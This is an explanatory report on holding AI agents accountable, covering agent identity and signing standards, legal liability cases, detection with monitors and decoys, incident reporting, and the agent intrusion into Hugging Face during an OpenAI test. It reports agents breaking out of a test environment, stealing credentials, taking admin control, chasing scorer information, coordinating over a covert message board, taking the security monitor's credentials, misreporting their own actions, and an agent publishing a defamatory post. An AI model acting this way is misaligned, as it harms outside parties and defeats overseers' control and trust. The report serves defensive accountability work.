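The agents that helped each other at Hugging Face are hard for both sides to explain. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the group information about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score should have refused. But many volunteers had little to lose, because they had nearly used up their computing budget or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. OpenAI had also trained the research model to work with other agents through an official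 collaboration tool, and it believes this training carried over to settings without the tool.

The two accounts are therefore partly compatible. Engineering errors explain how most of the agents got an opportunity, and dispositions help to explain why some of them took it. OpenAI's training records connect the two, since they show that the company unintentionally rewarded the behaviour it later called misaligned. The two causes still need different remedies. Closing the internet connection would have prevented Opus 4.7's attacks on a real company, but it would not have changed the model's tendency to carry on once it knew the company was real.

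## How can a bot be traced to someone who answers for it?

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in the Python programming language. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and had an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but nobody knew who was running it.

As Willison recounts, the agent had proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh rejected it, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the case, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent's post ran to about 1,100 words and contained made-up facts. About a quarter of the online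 comments he saw took the agent's side.

Shambaugh could answer the post in public, but he had no way to reach the operator. GitHub's activity records showed that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours into that stretch. This suggested that a program was doing the work but didn't identify who ran it. Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of its accounts. That would prove control of the account while letting the claimant remain anonymous.

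The operator came forward anonymously after six days. Shambaugh reports that they called the agent a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. They had run it on OpenClaw, with its own accounts, and switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. When the agent reported comments on its work, they usually told it to respond without asking them. After the attack drew criticism, they told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

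Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. These are one victim's estimates, and nobody can check the operator's story without the agent's full logs. The account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

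### Four steps from a bot to its principal

In the server purchase, the supplier may want to know who is behind the purchasing agent. The simplest evidence is the name the agent gives. Web crawlers have long identified themselves this way. Under the robots exclusion standard, which dates from 1994, a website publishes a file listing which crawlers may visit which pages, and each crawler gives its name when it requests a page. If a crawler overloads a site and its operator is cooperative, the site's owner can look up the name and contact the operator. But a bot can give a false name or present itself as an ordinary browser, and the standard can't stop a crawler from ignoring the file.

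A cryptographic signature makes it much harder for a bot to use a false name. The operator creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its website. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature from details such as the supplier's web address and an expiry time. The supplier's system fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Someone who copies the signature cannot use it on another site or after it expires.

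A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed those details, but that could be a thief who stole the key. The signature also doesn't show that the agent is behaving acceptably, because an agent can validly sign a thousand duplicate orders. It often identifies the operator rather than the principal. If a software firm hires out purchasing agents to hundreds of companies and signs all their requests with one key, the supplier learns the firm's name but not which company is buying.

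A delegation record, which is a signed statement of who authorised the agent and for what, can fill this gap. The company might state that the agent with a certain key may buy servers for up to $20,000 until Friday. If that agent passes the final negotiation to a second agent, it adds its own signed statement, which can narrow the permission but not widen it. The supplier's system checks every signature in the chain and compares the price with the lowest limit. This would make it harder for a price ceiling to get lost when one agent hands work to another, as it did in the experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues.

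The record proves that whoever holds the company's key granted the permission, but not that the permission still applies. After the company lowers the limit to $10,000, the old record's signature is still valid, so the supplier has to check with the company's system before closing the deal. The record also doesn't prove that the company would want this particular purchase, since an agent can buy the wrong servers without exceeding its limit.

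Finally, the supplier has to connect the company's key to a real company. A bank, a marketplace or an official register can check the company's documents and sign a statement that the key belongs to that company. The supplier then knows whom to invoice or sue. But the check may be poor, the documents may be forged, or the company may have no assets. If a different firm operates the agent, the supplier may also learn who has to pay but not who can switch the agent off.

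Some agents bypass this sequence by using their principal's login. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an agent that can shop from inside a customer's account. The shop can see whose account it is, but unless the agent identifies itself, the shop may not be able to tell whether the customer or the agent placed an order.

### What is in place so far

Web Bot Auth is a method for bots to sign their web requests. In 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the Internet's technical standards, set up a group to work on it. That year, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests, and Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, was checking the signatures. Amazon's cloud division was testing the method for customers who run browsing agents on its service. Support from these large companies could make signing common quickly,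 but it doesn't show what share of bots sign their requests or how many websites check the signatures.

Agents can also publish signed descriptions of themselves. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent has a "card" listing its skills and how to contact it. A 2025 version of the protocol let the publisher sign the card. The signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show whether the agent is good at the skills listed.

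Identifiers for individual agents are less settled. An operator may run thousands of agents under one key, and a supplier that wants to report one of them needs to say which. It is also unclear when an agent that changes should keep its identifier. MJ Rathbun's operator kept changing the agent's model, and OpenClaw lets an agent rewrite the file that describes its personality. If each change creates a new agent, an operator can easily erase a bad record. If the identifier stays the same, a good record may describe software that no longer behaves that way. Attaching the record to the operator or principal avoids some of this problem.

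Many websites already handle delegation with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. OAuth works well between one application and one service, but it is not enough for a chain of agents with different owners. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents, an early stage of standards work. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that their proposed controls need.

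### How many people are behind the agents?

Accounts and keys cost almost nothing to create, so the number of agents on a platform is a poor guide to the number of people behind them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had over 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 identified human principals, an average of 88 agents each. Someone may have good reasons to run 88 agents, but passing them off as independent, for example to vote for the same post, is a Sybil attack. People on Moltbook also posed as agents. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that 54% of the activity came from people, though he notes that some of them may only have been prompting their agents.

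A Sybil attack can raise a dishonest supplier's rating above an honest one's. Suppose a marketplace ranks suppliers by their average rating, from 1 to 5 stars. An honest supplier averages 4.5. A dishonest one has 10 genuine ratings with an average of 2, so it creates *s* fake buyers' agents that each give it 5 stars. Its average becomes (20 + 5*s*)/(10 + *s*). With 50 fake agents it matches the honest supplier, and with 90 it reaches 4.7. A longer genuine record gives little protection. If the dishonest supplier had 1,000 genuine ratings with the same average, it would need 5,000 fake agents to reach 4.5, but a script can create that many.

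If the marketplace links every account to a verified principal, it can count one rating per principal. The 50 agents then add only one rating, and the dishonest supplier's average rises only to 25/11, or about 2.3. Someone has to verify the principals. John Douceur, the computer scientist who described Sybil attacks in 2002, showed that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a large system can almost never rule out such attacks.

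Binding agents to principals has other benefits. If a marketplace bans a supplier for cheating, the supplier can't return the next day with a new agent. A principal who expects to pay for damage has a reason to supervise its agent. People affected by a malfunction have someone to contact, though that would not always be enough. MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the criticism and left the agent running. But GitHub or a court could have put more pressure on the operator if they had been named.

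### Objections to identifying agents

If an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, others can link its activity across sites. Suppliers could combine their records to work out what a company is buying, and a personal agent's activity could expose its user's health or politics. One solution is to give each site a different pseudonym and have a trusted intermediary record the real name behind them. A supplier often needs to know only that a verified buyer has authorised a purchase of this size, and cryptography can prove that without revealing the buyer's name. This limits what each supplier learns, but makes the intermediary an attractive target for thieves and governments.

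Anonymity also protects people with unpopular opinions, who may use an agent to help them publish. MJ Rathbun's operator had reason to fear retaliation, and Shambaugh withheld clues to their location because he did not want a witch hunt. US law protects anonymous speech, and courts often require a plaintiff to show that a claim has some merit before ordering a website to identify a user. A similar rule could apply to agents, with an intermediary releasing the operator's name only on a court order. Identification is easier to justify when an agent spends money, votes or changes someone else's system than when it reads or publishes. GitHub might therefore require a verified operator for proposed code changes but not for a blog.

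A name that makes an agent accountable also makes it easy to block, so large platforms may use identification to keep out competitors. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity illustrates this risk. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. Perplexity then declined to have its agent give a name that Amazon could use to recognise and block it.

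Amazon has since blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords. Amazon argues that shopping agents should operate openly and let businesses choose whether to take part, as delivery apps do with restaurants. But it also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages. Perplexity's explanation for Amazon's opposition, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, is that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

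Both sides have money at stake, and both have a point. An open signing standard helps a little, because any operator can publish a key without asking a platform's permission, but a shop can still refuse to admit the agent. Whether a dominant shop may turn away rival agents that identify themselves and behave well is a question for competition law that better signatures will not settle.

Verified identities are also worth stealing. If a stolen identity costs $20, the 50 fake raters now cost the dishonest supplier $1,000 instead of almost nothing. That stops the fraud only if the better rating would bring in less than $1,000. Identity theft can also put the blame on an innocent person, so a signature should prompt an inquiry but not settle who is responsible. Short-lived keys and hardware that prevents keys from being copied reduce the risk, but they do not help if someone opened the account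 with stolen documents.

The people most likely to cause harm may never enrol. Shambaugh points out that safeguards at the large AI companies do little about open models that people run on their own computers. Websites can respond by giving unidentified bots fewer permissions. For example, they might let these bots read public pages but hold anything they submit until a person has reviewed it. A bot can get around such limits by pretending to be human. To prevent that, a site would have to ask human visitors to prove they are human, and the privacy objection would then apply to everyone who uses the site.

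### Who is legally responsible?

Even when everyone involved in a harm is known, several of them may have contributed to it. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, ask whether a developer, deployer or user can escape responsibility by pointing to the system's autonomy. That argument has had little success so far. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly to blame.

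*Amazon v. Perplexity* tests who is responsible for an agent's actions. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's store. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought customers' permission to use their accounts did not matter because Amazon had not given the agent permission.

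On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. The Act applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court called the agent "a tool, not a person", so it had to decide whether Perplexity or its user had accessed Amazon's computers. According to Ropes & Gray, the agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user accessed the site. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could make ordinary users criminals. Three civil liberties organisations had urged the court to reject that reading, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

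McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying that their ruling did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including in tort, the law of civil wrongs. A court might also rule differently on an agent that contacts a shop from its developer's servers. Konnath (2026), in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

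Amazon then filed a new complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that a judge cut some of the new claims in December but let those about the agent on iPhones and iPads proceed.

The appeals court's reasoning shifts attention to users, who are the agent's principals. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which its customers have accepted. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments accompany McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue those customers. He fears that people would have to research whether they are allowed to visit each site they use. A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn, won an appeals ruling under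 the anti-hacking law. A court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban.

Principals can also be bound by purchases they did not want. Almost every US state has adopted a law under which two automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In the server purchase, the company gave the supplier reason to believe that its agent could spend $20,000. The company would probably have to honour the $15,000 deal, because the supplier had no way to know about the lower limit. If the supplier had ignored a delegation record showing the lower limit, the company would have a better case for refusing the deal.

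An operator's carelessness matters more when the bot harms a stranger. In the United States, a private individual who sues for defamation usually has to show that the publisher was at least negligent. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun let it write about named people and did not read its posts before they went online, which looks more like evidence of negligence than a defence. But a claim can make little progress until someone identifies the operator.

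Criminal hacking law is harder to apply when an agent breaks in without being told to. The court that upheld Robert Morris's conviction for his 1988 worm required proof that he meant to access other people's computers, though not that he meant to damage them. No one at OpenAI appears to have intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. A civil claim that OpenAI failed to isolate the agents properly would fit the facts better.

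Developers may face claims even when someone else runs their software. Goldman points to a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated RMG, the developer of software that ticket brokers apparently ran themselves to buy up scarce tickets. New European Union rules will treat software as a product if it goes on sale after 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defect without proving that the developer was careless. The rules do not cover reputational damage or companies' losses, so they would not have helped Shambaugh or Hugging Face.

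In most US states, a court reduces a careless victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. If a supplier loses $100,000 after leaving a login in a public document, and a court finds it 20% at fault, it recovers $80,000. A third party may also have been careless. Agents entered Hugging Face's systems after finding credentials that belonged to its users, so a court would have to consider a third party's mistake as well as OpenAI's and any by Hugging Face.

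ARI, a US policy group, compares three ways to handle harm by agents: ordinary lawsuits, immunity for companies that take agreed precautions, and no-fault schemes that compensate victims without deciding who was to blame. The first two do little for a victim who can't find the operator. A no-fault scheme could pay someone like Shambaugh even if the operator stayed anonymous. But if registered operators funded the scheme, they would be paying for harm done by operators who never registered.

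## How is misbehaviour noticed when each owner sees only part of it?

A victim can claim compensation only after someone has noticed the harm and connected it to a bot. In the server purchase, if the purchasing agent uses an employee's exposed login to confirm the delivery date, the company sees only the confirmed date and the supplier sees only a valid login, so neither has an obvious reason to investigate.

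### What each party can record

| Party | What it can record | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's operator | Instructions, the model's reasoning, the commands it issues and the replies it receives | What those commands changed inside someone else's system |
| The affected system's owner | Logins, requests, and files that someone opened or changed | Who runs the agent, what its instructions were and why it acted |
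| Services in between, such as networks, marketplaces and hosting firms | Which accounts and machines connected, when, and how much data moved | Often the content of the messages, and whether both owners had agreed to the exchange |

After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face could list what the agents had done but had to infer why. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning at OpenAI, found that they were mostly looking for clues about the scorer. Hugging Face also needed logs from a third place, a code sandbox that the agents had used, to reconstruct about 17,600 actions.

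An agent's own account is weak evidence of what it did. The agent Ash reported that it had deleted a secret that was still in the mailbox, and CyberBot II labelled its deletions as rescued sources. In May 2026, METR published a review of agents that four large developers were using internally. The review documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and some of those agents invented results or tried to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

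A log is better evidence than an agent's own report, provided that the agent cannot edit it. Operators find this hard to guarantee for logs on their own systems. When agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, they obtained credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. The receiving system's log is usually harder for the agent to reach. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises firms to treat what an agent reports about itself as a claim and check it against the receiving system's log.

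Two owners can also help protect each other's logs. Each new entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. Someone who controlled the whole log could still recompute all the later fingerprints, so the company and the supplier could send each other their latest fingerprint every evening. If an agent then broke into one of them and rewrote entries from earlier days, that log would no longer match the fingerprints the other had received. A match shows only that the entries haven't changed since the exchange, not that they were true when written.

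### How two companies found the same intrusion

OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network for open entry points. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal software package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and it continued. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but a network scan may have looked like part of a test of hacking ability.

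Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package service and took it down. The next day, responders found an account and programs that the agents had installed, along with signs that they had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version with the known weaknesses blocked. Responders had found the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that it existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

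According to OpenAI's event log, internal data first leaked from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. That day was the busiest of the attack, with 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals. Anzenna, a security vendor, writes that Hugging Face's AI tools correctly combined these signals into evidence of an attack but did not raise the alert's priority, so nobody on call heard about it. According to noze, the tools failed to combine the signals. Anzenna's version fits better with Hugging Face's notice, in which the company credits the combined signals with exposing the attack.

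The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after the first leak, when Hugging Face's security team had already cut network access. The company's notice of 16 July dates the detection only to "earlier this week". Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend contributed to the delay.

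OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, learned of the notice and on 17 July asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package service. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they examined files that the agents had stored in a user's account at another firm and found Hugging Face credentials among them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server. Comparing the two companies' findings was enough to connect the cases without advanced detection,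 nine days after the first leak.

The published timelines differ in places. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI, lists the company's enquiry under 16 July, while OpenAI's report gives 17 July. The Decoder reports that the attack lasted two and a half days, but Hugging Face's record covers four and a half, presumably because it includes the agents' preparations on other systems. In noze's account of that record, the agents were running commands on an outside application by 04:01 UTC on 9 July, but OpenAI dates the first such command to 08:30.

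The companies also differ on whether the agents changed Hugging Face's code. OpenAI reports that they altered a private repository on 13 July, whereas noze writes that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its code. The altered branch no longer existed by the end of the attack, which may explain the difference.

OpenAI now uses software to monitor its agents' reasoning far more widely, and claims that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate with hindsight, and its response on 27 June shows that an early alert is not enough. OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

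### Why most alarms are false

Responders have some reason to doubt an alert, because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose a platform handles one million agent sessions, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alerts are correct. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take one person about 168 hours.

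A detector that caught all 10 harmful sessions would hardly help, because it would still raise 1,000 false alerts. Reducing false alarms is more useful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, 9 of 109 alerts are real, or about 8%.

A second owner's records can reduce false alarms much further. Suppose the supplier has its own detector with the original error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the platform's. If staff act only when both detectors flag a session, they catch 8.1 harmful sessions on average (10 × 0.9 × 0.9) instead of 9. But false alerts fall from 1,000 to about 1 (1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001), so about 8 of 9 alerts are real.

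In practice, the two detectors' mistakes are seldom independent. Both owners may have bought the same detection software, and both detectors may react to the same harmless oddity, such as an unusually large order at the end of the financial year. If the supplier's detector also flags 10% of the sessions that the platform's detector wrongly flagged, about 100 false alerts remain alongside only 8 real ones.

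Requiring both detectors to agree also misses harm that only one owner can see. The supplier's detector is unlikely to flag the purchasing agent's use of an employee's valid login. If 5 of the 10 harmful sessions leave traces on only one owner's network, both detectors will flag only about 4 of the 10. The owners also have to establish that their records describe the same session. Signed requests would make this easier. Without them, staff have to compare times, addresses and credentials, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did on 20 July.

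It is therefore safer to use the second owner's signal to decide which alerts staff check first. Sessions that both detectors flag go to the top of the queue, and the others stay in the queue below them. If Anzenna's account is right, Hugging Face's system failed at this ranking step.

### Anomalies and decoys

An anomaly detector learns what is normal for a system and flags departures from it. If a purchasing agent usually makes about 40 requests an hour and rarely more than 60, 400 in an hour triggers an alert. The detector works without a description of the attack in advance, which helps with agents that improvise. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions by the agents at Hugging Face failed, and a burst of failed requests is a typical anomaly.

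An agent that uses a valid login at an ordinary pace is hard for such a detector to spot. Agents also behave differently from task to task, so a detector has to tolerate a wide range of behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. Participants warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also wanted records of the model's reasoning, which usually only the operator or the model's provider can supply.

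Security teams vary greatly in how well they detect intruders. Staff from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, posed as attackers at two organisations that had requested a test. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that at the first organisation, the testers took over several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security team noticing. The second organisation's team caught and isolated the first attempt, and intercepted some of the testers' activity when they started again from inside the network. Two organisations are too few to show how common either result is. The testers were also people, who cannot try as many routes in a night as a group of agents can.

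Decoys avoid much of the false-alarm problem. A decoy, also called a honeypot or canary, is a fake login, file or server that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so almost any use of it is worth investigating. Suppose a decoy catches 3 of the 10 harmful sessions, and one of the million harmless sessions triggers it by accident. Then 3 of its 4 alerts are real. The decoy misses most of the harmful sessions, so it can only supplement other detectors, but staff have time to investigate every alert it raises.

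A decoy login might have given Hugging Face an earlier warning. The agent that found 14 users' credentials on 10 July confirmed that they worked before sharing them at 09:41 UTC. If one of them had been a decoy, that check would have alerted Hugging Face about 19 hours before its production systems first leaked internal data. But a login left in public also attracts ordinary criminals and automated scanners, so this decoy would have produced many other alerts. OpenAI is adding decoys to its research systems but reports no results from them.

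### Watching a whole population of agents

Some misbehaviour is visible only in the combined activity of many agents. Suppose each of 1,200 agents normally makes one unusual request every ten days, and an alert is triggered only when a single agent makes five in a day. If every agent makes one on the same day, no agent triggers an alert, but the total is 1,200 instead of the usual 120. If the agents were acting independently, the daily total would typically vary by only about 11, the square root of 120. The excess of 1,080 is nearly 100 times that, so a monitor that tracked the total would detect it immediately.

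A monitor that counts every case equally can also miss a rise in serious ones. After the intrusion, OpenAI took one of the training runs behind its research model and searched the agents' reasoning for unauthorised communication between agents. The overall rate had stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents were not supposed to have, had risen sharply.

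A large change can also be harmless. A software update may change how thousands of agents behave on the same day, and Addbot's approved clean-up of Wikipedia would have looked alarming in any count of reverts. Population monitoring can show staff where to look, but someone still has to find out what the agents are doing and whether their principals want it.

Noticing misbehaviour also requires a view of the whole population of agents. A company can monitor all its own agents, and a marketplace can monitor all its traders' agents. But no single organisation can see the whole population in open environments, where Reid and colleagues expect population-wide failures to appear. OpenAI had the easiest version of this problem because it ran every agent involved, yet it still took weeks to recognise what the agents' messages to each other meant.

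### How long victims wait to hear

An operator that discovers its agent has harmed someone still has to tell the victim. The TechRadar article describes three recent delays. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May.

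These figures cover different periods, so they don't show which developer was slowest to warn its victims. The 84 days run from the breach to the victim's notification, while the 72 days run from the tip to its discovery. Google's four months end with the company's confirmation, and the victims may have heard earlier or later. The 84-day figure also combines the time OpenAI took to discover the breach with the time it took to report it. For Hugging Face, the delay from breach to notification was nine days, and OpenAI made contact within a day or so of the alert that led it to the credentials.

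Evidence can be lost when a victim learns of misbehaviour late. According to the article, organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. A victim that learns of an incident after 84 days has six days left to save its earliest records, and one that learns after four months may have no records left. It then has to rely on the operator's account of what the agent did.

A quick warning can also fail if it reaches someone who cannot act on it. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* gives the example of an analyst who detects a stolen login but does not know who can approve disabling the account. According to the same article, the FBI wants to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying those affected from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. It plans to do this by establishing contacts before an incident.

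After the Morris worm, the US defence research agency DARPA set up a response team, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University as an early solution to this problem. Administrators could report incidents to CERT, which passed on warnings and put them in touch with experts. CERT could not make a network's owner do anything, but it gave owners who did not know each other a common place to call. This suggests that a contact point can be useful without authority over every network. But it relies on owners to notice incidents, and the supplier that sees only a valid login has no reason to report one.

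### Who has to be told

Most reporting duties in the United States require the organisation that suffered the incident to tell its investors or the government. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists two that already apply: publicly traded companies must file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and certain defence contractors must report to the defence department within 72 hours.

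A broader reporting duty is pending under CIRCIA, a law Congress passed in 2022. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, organisations in 16 sectors, such as finance and transport, will have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The agency missed deadlines in October 2025 and May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US*. The White House was reviewing the rule in October 2026, and it should take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. One industry executive estimates that it will cover about 316,000 organisations.

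Developers' reports of serious incidents also go to public authorities under AI-specific laws in California and the European Union. NIST's slides from the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as formally notifying a designated government body.

None of these reporting duties gives the owner of a system a general right to hear from the operator whose agent broke in. Data-breach laws mainly protect people whose personal data was exposed, and the organisation that held the data usually has the duty to tell them. Hugging Face, for example, promised to contact affected parties "as required". A contract can require the operator to notify the owner, and participants in the NIST workshop called for stronger terms on notification by AI vendors. But a victim may have no such contract. Philadelphia's police,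 for example, presumably had none with Anthropic that covered false tips.

CIRCIA's proposed rule would also make organisations keep records of a reported incident for two years. But an owner can only report an incident it knows about, so logs kept for 90 days could still be deleted before the owner notices anything wrong.

### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which highly capable AI agents exceed their limits during training or testing. The document uses the term "super intelligence" (SI), which is now the US government's term for AI in official documents.

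According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. The guidance also covers near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents. OpenAI's discovery of the message board on 27 June would probably have counted as at least a near-miss.

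The guidance asks operators to define what each agent may do and to monitor the model, its harness, the computer it runs on and the network. Agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs. Operators should also test the monitors by trying to defeat them, since an agent's output might contain an attack on the software that reads it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also suggest decoys to reveal agents that have left their permitted area.

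The guidance recommends that, after an incident, operators keep time-stamped logs that are hard to alter and have both people and models from a different family check the main facts. METR's review of the Hugging Face intrusion would not have met the second recommendation, because it relied heavily on one of the models under investigation. The guidance also recommends replaying the incident to confirm that the improved controls would have caught it, which would be one way to test OpenAI's claim about its new monitoring.

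Under the guidance, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. In the Hugging Face case, that would include the customer whose application on Modal the agents took over. These practices are voluntary, but the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which could eventually make failing to inform a victim costly for a developer.

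The TechRadar article argues that the guidance still neglects outsiders. None of the affected organisations it lists was training or testing an advanced agent when the harm occurred, yet the guidance is mainly addressed to organisations that do. Developers following the guidance would revoke the credentials they control, but victims have to find and revoke the access an agent gained on their side. The guidance's list of things to monitor also omits accounts and access tokens, which are often the only part of an agent's activity that an outsider can see. The author's company sells security services, so he has an interest in this argument, but the gap he describes is real. The guidance includes warning victims, but it does not explain how victims can notice an intrusion themselves or what they should do after a warning.

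If a prompt injection causes an agent to break into a supplier's systems, the guidance's definition treats the action as instructed, so the case is not primarily a control incident. The supplier suffers the same intrusion either way, and it usually cannot tell from its own logs whether the agent was instructed, because that evidence is in the operator's records. A victim's right to information should therefore not depend on the classification.

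NIST also plans to update its general guidance on incident response and to examine how organisations should log AI activity and share evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This work may help outsiders.

### The case for independent investigation

Even when both owners publish what they know, each describes its own side. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's first notice as the victim's view, which OpenAI later completed. Both companies also had reasons to present themselves well, because OpenAI had to explain why it let a run continue after an alert and Hugging Face had to explain why its alert reached nobody.

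Shortly after the intrusion became public, METR proposed that AI companies record all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones more deeply. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them in depth. The investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together, and whether they would have gone further under other conditions. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

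The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers investigating misbehaviour to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In some cases, developers might retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing the basic facts from a narrower inquiry first.

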